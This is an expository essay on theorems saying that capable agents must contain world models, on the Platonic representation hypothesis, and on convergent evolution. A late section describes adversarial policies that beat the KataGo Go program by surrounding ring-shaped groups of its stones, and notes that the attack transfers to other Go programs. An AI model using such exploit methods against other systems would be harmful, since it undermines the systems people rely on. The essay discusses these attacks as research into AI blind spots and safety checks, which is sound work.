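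Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead dropped nearly all the conditions. They had to account for the many simple agents in artificial life research that do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices. We can therefore infer much less about any one system from this theorem than from Wentworth's, although it applies to far more systems.

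### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Later theorems use a stricter test, under which an agent has a model of its world if someone could reconstruct that model from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that agents pass this test if they make good decisions after a wide range of changes to their environment.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. Suppose the doctor diagnoses a disease whenever its probability is above 50%. We tell the doctor that an earlier treatment cured a fraction q of the patients who had the disease, and we vary q. If the doctor stops diagnosing the disease when q passes 37.5%, the probability before treatment must have been 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 80%. Other changes reveal what the doctor knows about causes. For example, if every patient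 has taken a drug that removes fever, a doctor who knows that infection causes fever will stop treating a normal temperature as a sign of health.

One can recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's success by asking about enough such changes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit very weak causes. The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable and to know which change has happened. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for most of what AI agents do.

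Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) removed this last restriction in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent acts over many steps in a world with a finite number of states, which it can see completely. The rules of the world never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal it is given is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, where n is the goal depth. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

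To recover the model, one gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door with probability P. The agent must press it 100 times, and it must commit at the start to one of two bets: that the door will open at most r times, or that it will open more than r times. When r is small, an optimal agent bets on "more". It switches to "at most" when r reaches about 100P, so a switch at 30 shows that P is about 0.3. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete model of what actions do. Its error is at most:

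> |P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P̂ is the recovered probability. For a true probability of 0.3, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Goal depth n | As successful as the best agent (δ = 0) | At least half as successful (δ = 0.5) | At least a tenth as successful (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

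An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore have a fairly accurate model, even if it often fails to achieve them. But the limit on the model's error is loose for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at a depth of 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the true probability, so even an optimal agent might treat the event as impossible.

The result does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind. Such an agent may pick the best action without modeling how likely that action is to work.

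They also tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### How much do the theorems assume?

The theorem requires competence at a number of goals that grows doubly exponentially with goal depth, as Cifuentes (2026) calculates in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. With only two states, two actions and a depth of two, the number is about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷. But the proof of Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of either-or goals, and Cifuentes obtains a model from even simpler ones, so this requirement weakens the theorem less than it seems to.

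Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of the world. He finds this extension counterintuitive, but it is weaker than it sounds. The goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first choice, the agent can pursue these goals optimally by moving at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the world behind its observations. For example, if every state looked the same, the agent would have nothing to learn.

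*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the assumption of competence at every goal with one of good average performance, which is much closer to what people can measure. It also shows that when part of the world is hidden, simple bets don't reveal how likely an agent thinks an outcome is. An agent that bets on rain makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To find out which, one has to offer it repeated choices between betting on rain and entering a lottery, varying the lottery's known odds. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

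The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A huge table that listed the right choice for every goal would satisfy them, because one could reconstruct the world's rules from the table. The theorems are therefore compatible with any architecture, but they imply that if an agent handles a wide range of long tasks, its behaviour contains information about how its world works.

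Richens and colleagues infer a limit on AI from this. If nobody can learn a good model of some domain in advance, no agent can be guaranteed to handle long tasks there. It would have to learn as it went along, only as fast as it could act and see the results. Critics of "model-free" AI, which learns what to do without building an explicit model, can also cite the theorem as evidence that such systems still face the difficulty of understanding the world.

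### When would two models have to match?

Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction the tests do not require, their memories must be the same apart from labels. For example, two agents that only have to bet on whether tomorrow will be wet or dry will each sort the past into days that favour one bet and days that favour the other. One agent may label the groups A and B and the other 1 and 2, but each letter will correspond to one of the numbers.

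Both conditions matter. An agent that also has to bet on wind needs more groups, and an agent with spare memory may keep details that an agent without it discards. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful. Real AI systems have plenty of spare memory and different training, so the theorem does not establish that their models will match, and experiments are needed to find out.

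### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each image or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks improve, their representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and text are both shadows of the same world, so networks trained on either will learn the same underlying structure.

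Huh and colleagues compared which items each network represents as similar, because the numbers inside two networks are not directly comparable. For each image, they found the nearest neighbours in each network's representation and measured the share that the two networks had in common. With 1,000 images and ten nearest neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours by chance, and two identical representations would share 100%.

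Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different designs, training data and objectives. Those that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. They then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision networks, although the highest similarity scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether that means strong similarity obscured by noise or a large remaining difference.

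Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence between neural networks. Fewer representations are suitable for a network that has to do many tasks. A larger network is more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the options further. These are plausible reasons for convergence, but they do not imply that it will be complete. Huh and colleagues note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so systems with different senses may never have the same information.

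Later work has questioned both the measurements and the explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Models may therefore agree about which items are close together without agreeing about the overall arrangement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the claim on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the challenge is that some of the reported similarity may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the number of possible correlations grows.

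*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are similar but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues say that representations converge on the probabilities of events in the world. Those probabilities are a fact about the world and not a representation, so it is unclear what converging on them would mean. This objection is partly about wording, since one could say instead that networks converge on the same knowledge of those probabilities.

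A shared human source of data would explain the agreement more simply than a shared reality. People decide what to photograph and write about, and a Wikipedia caption describes what a person found interesting in the picture. Networks that learn from such data could agree because they have all learned what people notice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need systems that had learned about the world without human-made data.

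### Eyes, wings and bacteria

Evolution offers a longer record of convergence, among designs that developed more independently. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a retina, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most very simple light sensors. In 1977 the biologists Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated that light-sensing organs had evolved independently at least 40 times. Powered flight evolved four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats.

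The similarities are greatest where physics leaves few options. A lens has to bend light to a focus, and a wing has to push air downwards. The details differ much more. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in the octopus they run behind it. A bat's wing is skin stretched over several long fingers, a pterosaur's was skin supported by a single finger, and a bird's is made of feathers. Insects have compound eyes, with many small lenses instead of one large one, and still see well enough to fly.

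Even identical starting points do not guarantee the same result. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one strain and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. This took about 31,500 generations, although citrate had been available to all twelve from the start.

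Humans, octopuses and flies inherited from a common ancestor closely related genes that help start eye development, so their eyes are not entirely independent inventions. Today's AI systems are much less independent of one another than those eyes are, so agreement among them is weaker evidence about a system with a different history.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go programs can outperform people without modeling the game as people do. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat the attackers, which relied on tricking KataGo into serious blunders. Their best-known method was to surround a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, a danger that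 KataGo failed to detect until too late.

KataGo's programmers gave it the rules, so it had an exact model of what each move does to the board, but it misjudged which positions were safe. Two players can therefore share a perfect model of how their world changes and still understand that world differently. Human experts learned to exploit this kind of mistake and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help, and KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against such attacks.

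The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. This is evidence that the programs had converged, but on a weakness that people do not share. They had similar designs and had learned mostly by playing against themselves, so they had rarely faced opponents who played this way. As Nayebi's theorem would suggest, they could perform well on average without making a distinction that their usual games rarely tested.

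### Inferring what an unknown system knows

Suppose engineers receive a sealed AI system of unknown design and find that it can run a warehouse, completing thousands of different orders that each take many steps. They can conclude that its behaviour contains fairly accurate information about how the warehouse normally works. They don't need to know the design, because the theorems depend only on competence. The tests should be varied and new to the system, since it could otherwise have memorised the answers.

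If the engineers never tested the system on a fire, they cannot conclude that it knows what happens in one. They also cannot conclude that it divides the warehouse into the categories people use, or stores its knowledge in a form people can read. If it is a neural network that learned from human text and images, it is reasonable to guess at first that it resembles existing networks. That guess is much weaker if the system learned from other sensors, or entirely from its own experience.

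Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. The KataGo result suggests that an extracted model could be accurate for ordinary situations but wrong in the rare ones where a safety check is most useful. When choosing what to ask the agent, engineers would therefore have to search for those rare situations deliberately, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of sampling typical ones.
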